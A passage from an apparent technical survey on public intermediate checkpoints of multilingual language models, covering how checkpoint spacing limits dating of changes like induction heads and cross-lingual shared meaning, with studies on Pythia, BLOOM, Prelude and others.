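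SmolLM3's main limitation is that it covers few languages. Its developers designed it for English, French, Spanish, German, Italian and Portuguese, and gave it some additional training on Arabic, Chinese and Russian. All six main languages use the Latin alphabet, and five are closely related to at least one of the others in vocabulary or grammar. A model can link *nation*, *nación* and *nazione* partly through their spelling, so evidence of shared meaning is stronger if it also appears for Arabic, Chinese or Russian.

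SmolLM3 also has no checkpoints from early in training. The first comes at 94.4 billion tokens. If multilingual text made up 12% of the data from the beginning, the model had seen about 11 billion tokens of it by then.

The European Open Source AI Index links to a public collection of SmolLM3's pretraining datasets and to its training configurations, which give the settings for each stage.

### Prelude

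Of the four families, Prelude has the most closely spaced checkpoints across a full-length training run, with one every 20.1 billion tokens. OpenEuroLLM published checkpoints during training and released the finished model in 2026.

OpenEuroLLM does not state how many of the run's 497 checkpoints are online. A user who needs every checkpoint from a particular period should check the branch list first, because one missing branch would double the gap between checkpoints at that point.

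OpenEuroLLM also gives two figures for the number of languages. The page for the checkpoints lists 36, including English, while the OpenEuroLLM announcement gives 35, probably because it leaves out English. The languages include all the official languages of the EU. The developers divided the data into 41 categories, since some languages have more than one variety, such as Bokmål and Nynorsk for Norwegian. They also published the number of tokens in each category, so users can see how much text each language had.

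Like SmolLM3, Prelude had a constant learning rate for most of its training. OpenEuroLLM raised the rate over the first 4,000 steps (34 billion tokens), held it constant until about step 953,600 (8 trillion tokens), and lowered it over the last 2 trillion tokens. Of the 497 checkpoints, one is from the initial rise, 396 are from the constant period, and 100 are from the final decline.

A researcher who wants to study only the effect of annealing needs just two downloads, because a separate repository for the finished model has one branch from before annealing and another from after it. When OpenEuroLLM announced the model, however, it had published the training data only for the period before annealing and was still preparing the rest. Until that data appears, outsiders can measure what changed during annealing but cannot trace it to particular texts.

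OpenEuroLLM lists a dataset called MultiSynt/MT among Prelude's data sources, and "MT" is a common abbreviation for machine translation. If the dataset does consist of translated documents, Prelude may have been trained on the same content in several languages. That could help it link words across languages in a way that ordinary web text would not, which matters for any study of shared meaning. Because the data is public, researchers can check how much there is for each language.

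OpenEuroLLM trained Prelude on sequences of 4,096 tokens and later extended the model to handle 256,000. The finished model's results on long documents may therefore not apply to most of the intermediate checkpoints. The consortium has also begun training a 32B model, which could eventually let researchers compare two sizes, but has not yet announced a checkpoint schedule for it.

### EuroLLM

EuroLLM covers 35 languages, including all the official EU languages, and its final weights are public. Körner and colleagues studied 26 checkpoints of the 1.7B model, from about 48 billion tokens to the end of training at 4 trillion, and they thank one of its developers, Mateusz Klimaszewski, for access to them. They name BLOOM and Apertus, but not EuroLLM, as the multilingual models with public checkpoints, so EuroLLM's intermediate checkpoints were apparently not public in January 2026.

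Their list also leaves out SmolLM3, although its checkpoints are public and more closely spaced than EuroLLM's. Checkpoints are easy to miss when developers publish them in a separate repository from the final model, as Hugging Face did.

EuroLLM may still have planned to release its intermediate checkpoints publicly. When EuroLLM (2024) introduced its 9B model, it said that "extra checkpoints" and a technical report would follow. The phrase could mean intermediate checkpoints or further finished models. The project has since released a 22B model in base and chat versions. Researchers who want the 1.7B series will probably have to ask for it.

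EuroLLM's intermediate checkpoints may be worth requesting, because its training data changed in a way not documented for any of the four families with public checkpoints. For the first 3.6 trillion tokens, half of the text was in English, and most of the parallel text (sentences paired with their translations) had English on one side. For the last 400 billion tokens, the English share fell to 32.5%, and the parallel text linked many languages directly to each other.

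At the same point, EuroLLM's developers also reduced web text from 77% to 46.6% of the data and raised the share of high-quality sources, such as Wikipedia and books, from 9% to 34.4%. If translation between Finnish and Polish improves in the last phase, either the new parallel text or the generally better data could be the cause. To separate the two effects, someone would have to resume training from the end of the first phase and change only the parallel text, which requires the training state or a close substitute.

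### Models trained for a single study, and models of single languages

Researchers who cannot find suitable checkpoints can train a small model themselves. Körner and other researchers at LMU Munich did so for *Copy First, Translate Later*. Their 1.7B model covers nine languages, and its 200 checkpoints are 185 million tokens apart, less than a hundredth of Prelude's spacing. The series ends at about 37 billion tokens, before the first checkpoint of SmolLM3, Apertus 8B or EuroLLM 1.7B.

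A model like this is useful for studying how a multilingual model begins to learn. Its developers choose the languages, the data and when to save each checkpoint, and they can repeat the run with one of these changed. But the model remains weak. It was trained on 37 billion tokens, about a tenth as much text as BLOOM, which is itself far behind recent models, so researchers cannot use it to study how abilities that need trillions of tokens develop.

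Models trained on only one language can serve as a control. OpenEuroLLM's *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2* (2025) describes models that share the same size, architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Each was trained on 100 billion tokens of a different language and has a public checkpoint for every 1,000 training steps.

Suppose a researcher finds similar internal structures for Finnish and Spanish in Prelude. If separately trained Finnish and Spanish models develop the same structures, joint training cannot have caused the similarity; if they don't, joint training becomes a more plausible explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the separately trained models are smaller than Prelude and were trained on different text, and web text in one language always contains some of another. The 38 models are also well suited to the simpler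 question of whether some languages take more text to learn than others.

### Choosing a model for a research question

BLOOM is the best choice for studying the effect of model size, despite its gaps. It has five sizes at matching token counts and a sixth that is 25 times as large as the next largest. Apertus has only two sizes, and SmolLM3 and Prelude have one each. Researchers who use BLOOM for this should leave out the duplicated files and treat the result as a comparison of a few moments in training.

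Public checkpoints cover the very beginning of training poorly. BLOOM's smaller models have two checkpoints each within the first 11 billion tokens, which is enough to show that something changed early but not how quickly. Prelude's first checkpoint is at 20.1 billion tokens. A research group studying anything that happens before then will probably learn more by training its own small model, with checkpoints every few hundred million tokens, than by using any of the public families.

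SmolLM3 and Prelude are the two options for studying slow changes over trillions of tokens. Both have regular schedules and long periods with a constant learning rate. SmolLM3 is a third of the size, so each test takes about a third as much compute, and Hugging Face has stated exactly which checkpoints exist. Prelude has many more languages and potentially more than four times as many checkpoints. It makes sense to develop a method on SmolLM3 and then use Prelude to see whether the result extends to languages such as Finnish, Hungarian or Greek.

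The choice also depends on which languages the researcher wants to study. Prelude is the natural starting point for the smaller European languages, because its developers published the amount of text for each. BLOOM's documentation gives the share of training data for 13 Indic languages and 21 Niger-Congo languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, though most of the Niger-Congo languages have too little text for the model to learn much. For languages outside both groups, Apertus may be the only option. Its 8B checkpoints start only after 210 billion tokens, but this matters less for a rare language, since the model may have seen very little of it by then.

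Researchers studying changes in training data can use the boundary between SmolLM3's first two stages to see the effect of a new mix at a constant learning rate, and Prelude's two annealing branches to see the combined effect of new data and a falling rate. EuroLLM's last phase is the most relevant to parallel text, if they can get the files. SmolLM3 has the most complete set of checkpoints for studying whether post-training alters what the model learned about several languages.

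Researchers interested in large models can choose between Apertus 70B and BLOOM 176B. Apertus was trained on about 40 times as much text and is closer to the models people use now. BLOOM has a known schedule and an earlier first checkpoint, but running it takes several large GPUs. Neither series is a good place to start a new line of work, because a failed experiment uses far more compute on a 70B model than on a 3B model.

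English, French, Spanish and Portuguese are the safest languages for checking one result across several model families, because BLOOM, SmolLM3 and Prelude all cover them and Apertus almost certainly does. The best point for comparing all four families is around 200 billion training tokens. BLOOM 1.7B and Apertus 8B both have a checkpoint at about 210 billion, SmolLM3 has one at 189 billion, and Prelude's tenth is at 201 billion.

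Even at that point, the models have seen very different amounts of non-English text. If each model's overall non-English share applied from the start, BLOOM would have seen about 147 billion non-English tokens (including code), Prelude 40 billion and SmolLM3 23 billion. A researcher who finds that BLOOM is ahead at 200 billion tokens should therefore repeat the comparison at equal amounts of non-English text. To match BLOOM's 147 billion, SmolLM3 would need about 1.2 trillion tokens in total and Prelude about 730 billion. Both have checkpoints near those totals, if all of Prelude's checkpoints are online.

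## How checkpoint spacing limits what can be dated

Researchers can date a change in a model only to the interval between two consecutive checkpoints. Pythia's checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart for most of training, Prelude's about 20 billion, and Apertus 8B's roughly 210 billion, according to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026).

### What two neighbouring checkpoints can show

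Suppose a researcher tests a series of checkpoints and finds a mechanism absent at one and present at the next. The mechanism formed somewhere in the gap:

last checkpoint without it < time of formation ≤ first checkpoint with it

If the mechanism is already present at the first checkpoint, the researcher knows only that it formed between the start of training and that checkpoint.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) dated each change to the midpoint of the gap between checkpoints, which is wrong by at most half the gap. They found the gap by binary search, testing a checkpoint in the middle of the series, discarding the half that could not contain the change, and repeating. This takes at most eight tests for Pythia's 154 checkpoints and nine for Prelude's 497, so even a dense series needs few tests. But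 the method assumes that a model keeps what it has learned. Baherwani and colleagues checked this for their tasks. The assumption fails for the small Pythia model that gained, lost and regained the answer "Tokyo" for the capital of Japan, where a binary search could have found any of several changes.

A change that takes fewer tokens than the gap between checkpoints usually looks sudden. If it takes D tokens and the checkpoints are Δ tokens apart, the chance that a checkpoint falls partway through it is D/Δ. With Prelude's spacing, a change that takes 5 billion tokens has a one in four chance of showing an intermediate value. Otherwise the mechanism is absent at one checkpoint and complete at the next, whether it grew steadily or all at once.

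A series of checkpoints can also miss a structure that forms and then disappears. If the structure lasts L tokens, and L is less than the checkpoint spacing Δ, the probability of missing it is 1 − L/Δ. With checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart, a structure that lasts 5 billion tokens has a three in four chance of being missed.

Two changes that occur between the same two checkpoints also appear simultaneous, whichever came first. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) has an example from OLMo 2. The 1B model could copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested, at 21 billion tokens. It later learned, between 315 and 839 billion tokens, to hold back when no label was repeated, so copying came first. The 7B model could already do both at the first checkpoint tested, at 42 billion tokens, so the order is unknown. Ai2 has published earlier checkpoints of the 7B model, and testing those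 might show the order.

### Even and logarithmic spacing

A developer with room for N checkpoints in a run of T tokens can space them evenly:

tₖ = kΔ, where Δ = T/N

or logarithmically, with each checkpoint a constant factor r after the last:

tₖ = t₁ · rᵏ⁻¹, where r = (T/t₁)^(1/(N−1))

Even spacing gives the same precision in tokens throughout. Logarithmic spacing gives the same precision as a percentage of the tokens seen so far.

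In a run of 10 trillion tokens, 500 even checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart. Sixty logarithmic checkpoints starting at 1 billion tokens have r = 10,000^(1/59) ≈ 1.169, so each comes about 17% after the last. The gap after a checkpoint at t tokens is (r − 1)t. It equals the even gap when

(r − 1)t = Δ, or t = Δ/(r − 1) = 20 billion/0.169 ≈ 118 billion tokens

Before that point, the 60 logarithmic checkpoints are closer together than the 500 even ones. After it they are further apart, and the last gap is enormous:

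| Tokens seen | Gap with 500 even checkpoints | Gap with 60 logarithmic checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 20 billion (before the first checkpoint) | 0.3 billion |
| 10 billion | 20 billion (before the first checkpoint) | 1.7 billion |
| 100 billion | 20 billion | 17 billion |
| 1 trillion | 20 billion | 169 billion |
| End of the run | 20 billion | 1.4 trillion |

A mixed schedule combines the close early spacing of the logarithmic series with the close later spacing of the even one. The developer saves the first 31 logarithmic checkpoints, which reach 108 billion tokens, and then one every 20 billion tokens from 120 billion. This makes 526 checkpoints, only 26 more than the even series. For a model of Prelude's size, the extra weights would take up less than half a terabyte. A team with less storage could widen the later gaps to 100 billion tokens and move the switch to about 590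 billion, for a total of 136 checkpoints.

Developers also know some important dates in advance, such as when they will change the data or start lowering the learning rate. It makes sense to save an extra checkpoint just before each one.

Pythia already has a mixed schedule. The step number doubles between its early checkpoints (r = 2), so the formula gives a crossover at t = Δ, or step 1,000, which is where EleutherAI switched to even spacing. But doubling is coarse for the part of training in which induction heads form, where the checkpoints are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000.

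Researchers can also sample unevenly from evenly spaced checkpoints. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, which follows internal directions linked to character traits, uses 17 of Olmo 3 7B's checkpoints, eight of them from the first 63 billion tokens. The researchers could not sample Apertus 8B that early because its first checkpoint is at 210 billion tokens. A trait already present at the first checkpoint can therefore be dated only to somewhere in the first 210 billion tokens for Apertus, compared with the first 4.2 billion for Olmo 3.

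### Induction heads as a test case

The best-known date in this field comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which places the formation of induction heads between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. For its small models, the window is about 1 to 3 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saved those models every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens, so the window contains some 40 checkpoints.

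Olsson and colleagues' larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, had only about 15 checkpoints each, at step numbers that double. For four of the six sizes, checkpoints fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one is inside the 2.5 to 5 billion token window. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that this low time resolution makes these models weaker evidence that induction heads and better use of context appear together.

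Most public series would do no better. The table shows where the 2.5 to 5 billion window falls in five of them:

| Series | Tokens per step | Window in steps | Checkpoints inside | Nearest checkpoints outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2.1 million | 1,192 to 2,384 | Step 2,000 | Steps 1,000 and 3,000 |
| OLMo 7B | 4.4 million | 565 to 1,130 | Step 1,000 | Start of training and step 2,000 |
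| OLMo 2 32B | 8.4 million | 298 to 596 | None | Start of training and step 1,000 |
| BLOOM 560M | 0.5 million | 4,768 to 9,537 | None | Steps 1,000 and 10,000 |
| Prelude | 8.4 million | 298 to 596 | None | Start of training and step 2,400 |

Large models train on many tokens per step, so saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps can miss the window entirely. The 375B model described in *K2-Horizon* (2026) trained on about 34 million tokens per step, so a checkpoint at step 1,000 would come almost 30 billion tokens after the window closed. By contrast, the 1.7B model that Körner and colleagues trained for their own study has 13 or 14 checkpoints inside the window.

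Pythia's heads seem to form slightly before the window. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) puts them at around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, based on eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) scored each head in Pythia 1B by how much more attention it pays to the token an induction head should look at than it would if it spread its attention evenly. The head that ends up strongest scored 3.9 at step 512 and 172 at step 3,000.

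Xu's summary dates induction in this model to about 6 billion tokens because the main analysis used ten checkpoints, with none between steps 512 and 3,000. But in a separate test of the scoring method, the best head already scored 125 at step 1,000, so at least one strong induction head had formed by 2.1 billion tokens. Anyone can date induction more precisely by downloading two more checkpoints.

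### Why the date does not carry over to other models

Induction heads don't form after a fixed amount of text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with many combinations of batch size and sequence length, saving 30 checkpoints in each run of 1 billion tokens. They added six Pythia models and fitted a formula for the number of steps before the heads start to form:

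steps = e^13.26/(B^0.37 · C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences per batch and C is the number of tokens per sequence, so multiplying the number of training steps by B × C gives the number of tokens seen. With larger batches and longer sequences, the heads appear after fewer steps but more tokens. Model size made no measurable difference.

For Pythia's settings, the formula gives about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. This agrees with Xu's scores if the heads start to form at around step 400, are still weak at step 512 and are strong by step 1,000. Pythia was among the models used to fit the formula, though, so this is not an independent test. "When the heads form" can also mean either when a score starts to rise or when it passes some threshold, and in Pythia these points may be a billion tokens apart.

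Small batches can make induction heads form after much less text. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), a small baseline model formed them between about 15 and 30 million words into training, roughly a hundredth of the text in Olsson's window.

The formula is less reliable for other large runs. For Olsson and colleagues' small models, which used sequences of 8,192 tokens and about 1 million tokens per step, it predicts the change at about 0.4 billion tokens, but they saw it at 1 to 3 billion. Their sequences were longer than those used for the fit, and they raised the learning rate over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed the heads. For Prelude the formula predicts about 1.7 billion tokens, but Prelude's steps are four times as large as any in the fit.

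Theory cannot yet predict when an induction head will form in a new model reliably enough to replace saving early checkpoints. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, showed that in a simplified model, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the sequence length. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads form in fewer training steps when sequences are longer. They suggest that longer sequences make the right token harder to find, but in natural text also supply more repeated phrases and more tokens per step. Which effect is stronger may depend on the task.

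### Heads that change their role

A series that starts late can also miss how the first induction heads changed. Xu found that the heads that do induction when it first appears and those that do it at the end of training overlap by only about a third in each of three models. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts relative of OLMo, the scores of the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. Both began to attend to earlier copies of the current token instead. When Xu switched off one of them in the final model, induction still got worse, so that head had taken on another part of the induction process. In Pythia, the heads that stopped doing induction became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token, and switching them off in the final model made no clear difference.

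*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* describes another case of attention heads changing roles. Function-vector heads, which help a model work out a task from examples in its prompt, appeared in Pythia at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. Many of them had earlier been strong induction heads. If SmolLM3's heads developed on a similar timetable, its first checkpoint, at 94 billion tokens, would show them only in their new role.

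### Sudden changes and sparse checkpoints

Xu also tracked attention sinks in OLMo 1B. They rose from 7% of heads at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion, which Xu calls a sharp transition. In OLMoE they rose from 3.5% at 20 billion tokens to 42% at 104 billion, which Xu calls gradual. The two rises were about equally fast per token, at 0.43 and 0.46 percentage points per billion, but OLMo's was more than three times as fast per doubling of tokens seen. Whether a rise looks sharp or gradual therefore depends partly on the scale, and Xu acknowledges that the true change could be sharper or smoother than the ten checkpoints show. The original OLMo series has a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps. If this later version does too, there are dozens more between 117 billion and 264 billion tokens.

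The same caution applies to multilingual models. Holmström and colleagues call a change in the 1.1B BLOOM model abrupt, but it happened somewhere between 5 and 52 billion training tokens.

The choice of measure can also make a change look sudden. Accuracy depends only on the model's top prediction, so the right token can climb from last place to second without changing the score. Aoyama and colleagues found that the right token's average rank improved slightly before accuracy at continuing repeated patterns rose.

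Researchers can still study what caused a change that happened between two checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues took the last Pythia checkpoint before a model could do a task and the first one after, then copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. This recovered most of the missing performance, which is good evidence that new attention patterns made the difference. The two checkpoints were up to 2.1 billion tokens apart, however, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the patterns formed.

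Many changes happen gradually. When Xu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to track features through Pythia's checkpoints, they found that most features form this way, and that their directions keep shifting until late in training, even after their meaning has settled.

### Why two checkpoints differ in more than tokens seen

Two checkpoints of a run differ in the number of tokens seen, often in the learning rate, and sometimes in the data and the way the developer produced the weights. The discussion so far has assumed that only the number of tokens differs.

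A high learning rate changes the weights by a large amount at each training step, which adds noise to them. When the rate falls, much of this noise disappears and the model improves quickly. For example, *modern-1024x24* is a small model trained on a single GPU. Its loss on unseen text fell from about 3.6 to 3.10 during 14,700 steps at a constant rate, then to 2.76 during the last 3,800 steps as the rate fell to zero. Some of the second drop came from training on more text, and one small model is weak evidence for larger ones.

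A checkpoint at 300 billion tokens from a 1-trillion-token run was trained on as much text as the finished model of a 300-billion-token run, but it has not been annealed. A mechanism may also be present but too noisy to pass a researcher's threshold until the learning rate falls, so it would seem to form during annealing.

Researchers can measure the difference with models that OpenEuroLLM (2025) released with the group Open-sci, by comparing a finished 300-billion-token model with the checkpoint at the same point in a longer run. The models have up to 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 50 billion, 300 billion or 1 trillion tokens, and all their intermediate checkpoints are public.

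Models that have seen the same number of tokens and finished their training schedules can still differ if they took different numbers of steps. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) reports training a 170M model on 100 billion tokens twice, once in 20,000 steps and once in 200,000. A score for how sharply the last layer changes the model's internal representation was 1.93 with 20,000 steps and 7.24 with 200,000. Researchers comparing model families should therefore report steps as well as tokens.

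The 375B K2-Horizon model switched to a new data mix after 7.05 trillion tokens, with more web text and with code-reasoning data in place of some of the source code. At the same point, its developers discarded the optimizer's running averages and raised the learning rate again from almost zero over 1,000 steps, or about 34 billion tokens. If a mechanism changed just after the switch, any of these changes could be the cause, and closer checkpoints alone could not show which.

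Developers may also restart the step count at each stage, as with K2-Horizon. The Olmo 3 checkpoints used in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* include a step 1,000 from each of three stages, so dating a checkpoint by step number alone can be off by trillions of tokens. Sun and Dredze avoided such problems in 2024 by excluding models trained in several stages. Excluding such models is harder now because Olmo 3, SmolLM3, Apertus and Prelude all changed their data during training.

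An averaged model has no single position on the training timeline. Each of the three runs behind the final OLMo 2 7B had seen 50 billion tokens since they split, but their average draws on 150 billion. A researcher who finds something new in the averaged model should also look for it in the three runs. If any of them has it, it formed before the averaging, and if none does, the averaging probably produced it.

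### How releases from before and after annealing help

A checkpoint from just before annealing lets researchers separate slow learning from the effects of the final stage. The difference between a mid-run checkpoint and the finished model has two parts:

finished − mid-run = (pre-annealing − mid-run) + (finished − pre-annealing)

OpenEuroLLM has published Prelude both before and after annealing, so researchers can measure the changes before and during annealing separately. A mid-run checkpoint taken after the learning rate's initial rise has the same rate as the pre-annealing version. If a mechanism is missing at 4 trillion tokens but present in the pre-annealing version, the falling learning rate cannot explain it. If it appears only in the annealed version, it formed or became detectable during the last 2 trillion tokens, and the intermediate checkpoints can narrow down when.

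The second part still mixes the effects of a lower learning rate and any change in the data. To separate them, someone could take the pre-annealing weights and lower the rate while training on the earlier data, which is already public. They would have to start with an empty optimizer state, as K2-Horizon's developers did at their boundary. A short run might show whether the lower rate alone produces the mechanism.

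A more thorough approach is to anneal a copy of every checkpoint. pre-to-post-olmo's *Math-Models* does this for 15 points in the training of a 1B OLMo 2 model on mathematics. Researchers can compare the annealed copies fairly because each works like the finished model of a shorter training run.

The amount of extra training needed to anneal checkpoints depends on their spacing. Suppose annealing a checkpoint takes 10% as many tokens as it was already trained on. Annealing 15 evenly spaced checkpoints would then take 80% as many tokens as the original run. If each checkpoint had instead been trained on twice as many tokens as the previous one, annealing all 15 would take less than 20%, because most would come early in the run. A developer could therefore publish hundreds of ordinary checkpoints and anneal only a few, spaced logarithmically.

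### When denser checkpoints would add nothing

More checkpoints don't help if the model never learns the task. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* also tested Pythia 1.4B at six checkpoints, and the model performed at chance at all six. Testing all 154 would probably have given the same result.

Noise in the test also limits what can be dated. In the OLMo 2 1B result, the model wrongly gave a label on 63%, 73% and 60% of prompts at the first three checkpoints and on 13%, 3% and 17% at the last three. With 30 prompts, a share of 60% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If the fall from 60% to 13% was steady over the 524 billion tokens between the third and fourth checkpoints, a 9-point drop would take about 100 billion tokens. Checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart would then differ mostly by chance, and the researchers would need more prompts before closer checkpoints could help.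 If the fall was sudden, closer checkpoints would still be useful.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes a similar problem in fine-tuning. The researchers wanted intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, whose weights are not public, so they tried splitting the training examples into parts and fine-tuning on one part after another. Small parts produced no measurable change, and large parts were too coarse to capture the transition the researchers were looking for.

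Some questions also require fewer checkpoints. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) examined how Pythia models identify which person a sentence refers to. Individual components changed during training, but the models' overall method often stayed the same. A few checkpoints may therefore be enough to study that method, whereas tracking a single attention head requires many.

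For a claim about a type of model, additional runs can be worth more than additional checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues used ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes, with different random starting weights. The same ability appeared at different times in different runs, and some of the smallest models never acquired it. If dates vary between runs with a standard deviation s, and each change is equally likely to fall anywhere in its gap, the standard error of the average date over n runs is

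√((s² + Δ²/12)/n)

With s = 10 billion tokens and one run, reducing the gap from 4 billion to 2 billion lowers the error from 10.07 billion to 10.02 billion. Adding a second run lowers it to about 7.1 billion.

The timing of basic attention heads may vary less between runs. Aoyama and colleagues found similar dates for induction heads across three random seeds, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token appeared at roughly the same checkpoints in every run of the 14M Pythia model. Closer checkpoints would date these heads more precisely but would not show which head to expect in the next run. In *What Survives the Reset*, 12 different heads became induction heads across three runs of the baseline model, and none did so in all three.

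## When meaning becomes shared across languages, seen at different checkpoint densities

A multilingual model could represent the meaning of *house*, *casa* and *Haus* separately for each language, or in one form shared by all three. Researchers call the second arrangement a shared concept space, and experiments on finished models support it. Researchers have tried to find out when it develops during training in seven studies published since 2022. They had between 4 and 200 usable checkpoints per model, and those with closely spaced early checkpoints have generally found that the shared space develops earlier.

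### Retraining XLM-R to get 39 checkpoints

Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, studied XLM-R, a model trained on 100 languages to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one. They needed intermediate checkpoints, so they retrained the 270-million-parameter version and saved 39 of them, one every 5,000 steps up to step 50,000 and then one every 50,000 steps up to 1.5 million. Each batch held 1,024 sequences. If every sequence had 512 tokens, the longest input XLM-R accepts, the first checkpoint came after about 2.6 billion tokens, and those after step 50,000 were about 26 billion tokens apart.

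At each checkpoint, simple probes were trained on the model's last layer to identify parts of speech, find which words are grammatically linked, name the type of link, and determine whether one sentence follows from another. Transfer was measured by training a probe on one language and testing it on another. A probe trained on Italian can work on Russian only if the model represents the property similarly in both languages.

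Within a single language, the model learned quickly. By step 20,000, the probe for grammatical links had reached 98% of its best accuracy in every language. Transfer between languages took longer, with the average language pair reaching 98% of its best at step 115,000 for grammatical links, 200,000 for parts of speech, 209,000 for types of link and 274,000 for sentence inference. Of the 13 languages in all four tests, 12 acquired the skills in the same order, but only about 21% of language pairs did.

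Blevins and colleagues conclude that the model learns to transfer between languages throughout pretraining. However, the 98% threshold could exaggerate how late this happens. A language pair that reaches 90% of its best performance by step 20,000 and then improves slowly for another 300,000 steps counts as late, even though most of the shared structure formed early.

Reading only the last layer could also distort the dates. The best layer beat the last by 7.6 percentage points on average at naming types of link, and information moved towards lower layers as training continued. Some late changes may therefore reflect information moving between layers rather than the model gaining or losing it.

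### Three studies of BLOOM

BLOOM's public checkpoints let researchers study a large multilingual model without training one, but there were few of them. In *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024) had six usable checkpoints for the 560M model, eight for the 1.1B and four for the 1.7B. For each language, they found the 50 neurons (here, positions in an activation) that best revealed a grammatical property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. They counted how many of the 50 each pair of languages shared.

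They also fine-tuned each checkpoint on English examples and tested it in other languages. Language pairs that shared more neurons transferred better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.72 depending on the model and task. This supports the idea that shared neurons help transfer, although a generally better checkpoint could also score higher on both neuron overlap and transfer.

The smallest model had the highest overlap for most of training, but this comparison has a problem. Two random sets of 50 neurons also overlap, by an expected share of

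chance overlap = 50/d

where d is the number of neurons in the activation. That is 4.9% for the 560M model (d = 1,024) and 2.4% for the 1.7B model (d = 2,048). In the finished 560M model, the overlap for grammatical case averaged only 7%, so the difference in chance overlap is large enough to matter.

Overlap fell almost to zero at step 600,000 in the 560M model and at step 400,000 in the 1.1B. Wang and colleagues suggest that small models may pass through poor states during training, but say faulty checkpoints could also explain the drops. Both checkpoints performed badly in English too. The 560M model had clear overlap again by the end of training, only about 26 billion tokens after its drop, which makes a faulty file more likely.

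Only the 1.7B model showed steady growth, and Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may avoid such drops. But the model's four usable checkpoints all lie between 52 and 210 billion tokens, so they would have missed a drop before or after that range. Wang and colleagues also note that more closely spaced checkpoints might show a different trend.

Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, compared whole patterns of activity in the 7.1B BLOOM model. They gave it translations of 100 Bible verses, averaged the activity of the neurons in each layer over the words of a verse, and joined the layers into one long list of numbers. Their measure of shared meaning was

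alignment = average similarity of the same verse in two languages − average similarity of different verses in two languages

The subtraction removes any similarity that two languages have regardless of content. Alignment grew during training and was higher in larger models. In the finished 7.1B model, it was strongest in the middle layers, and it appeared even between languages with different scripts, such as Chinese and Arabic.

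Zeng and colleagues also found neurons tied to single languages. Switching off those for Hindi raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 220% in Hindi but by no more than 12% in eight other languages. The Arabic neurons were less specific, and switching them off raised perplexity by at least 47% in every other language. These tests show that the model uses language-specific neurons, but the similarity scores do not show that it uses the shared patterns. Bible verses are also unusual text, full of names that many languages spell alike, and a model may have seen many translations of them.

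Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, combined measurement with intervention. They collected sentences for 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", and translated the sentences into BLOOM's languages. For each concept and language, they selected the 500 neurons whose activity best distinguished sentences containing the concept from other sentences. In the 560M model, pairs of languages shared on average about a sixth of the neurons selected for the same concept. Two random sets of 500 from the model's roughly 100,000 candidate neurons would share only about 0.5%.

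They then set the "earthquake" neurons identified from Spanish text to their usual activation level for that concept and let the model write without a prompt. At step 10,000, or about 5 billion tokens, it wrote mostly in Spanish. At step 100,000, or 52 billion tokens, it wrote mostly in English, even though the neurons still came from Spanish text. At the later checkpoints, the neurons seem to have represented the concept independently of language, and the model defaulted to the most common language in its training data. The overlap between the neurons that represented a concept in different languages also grew until step 100,000 and then hardly changed.

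On this evidence, the shift happened between 5 and 52 billion tokens, and BLOOM has no 560M checkpoint in between. The 5-billion limit depends on a file that Wang and colleagues discarded because it was identical to the one labelled step 500,000. The model's clumsy Spanish suggests that the file does come from early in training. Riemenschneider and Frank left out two later checkpoints that were apparently corrupted. Their results stop at step 400,000, which suggests that the file with the sudden drop at step 600,000 was one of the two.

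They explain sharing as a form of compression, in which a model with limited capacity saves space by storing a concept once instead of once per language. If this were the whole explanation, larger models should share less or start later. But the 7.1B model showed the same trends as the 560M model, and Zeng and colleagues found more alignment in larger models. BLOOM's five smaller sizes would be ideal for testing when sharing starts if they had checkpoints between about 10 and 52 billion tokens.

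To see the early changes in more detail, Riemenschneider and Frank trained a 257M model on 16 languages, saving it at every power of two up to step 131,072 and every 5,000 steps. By step 512, languages with the same script or from the same family had begun to group together. Script was not the only factor, since Germanic and Romance languages matched each other better than either matched the African languages in the data, although all of them use the Latin alphabet.

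### Multilingual facts in an English-centred model

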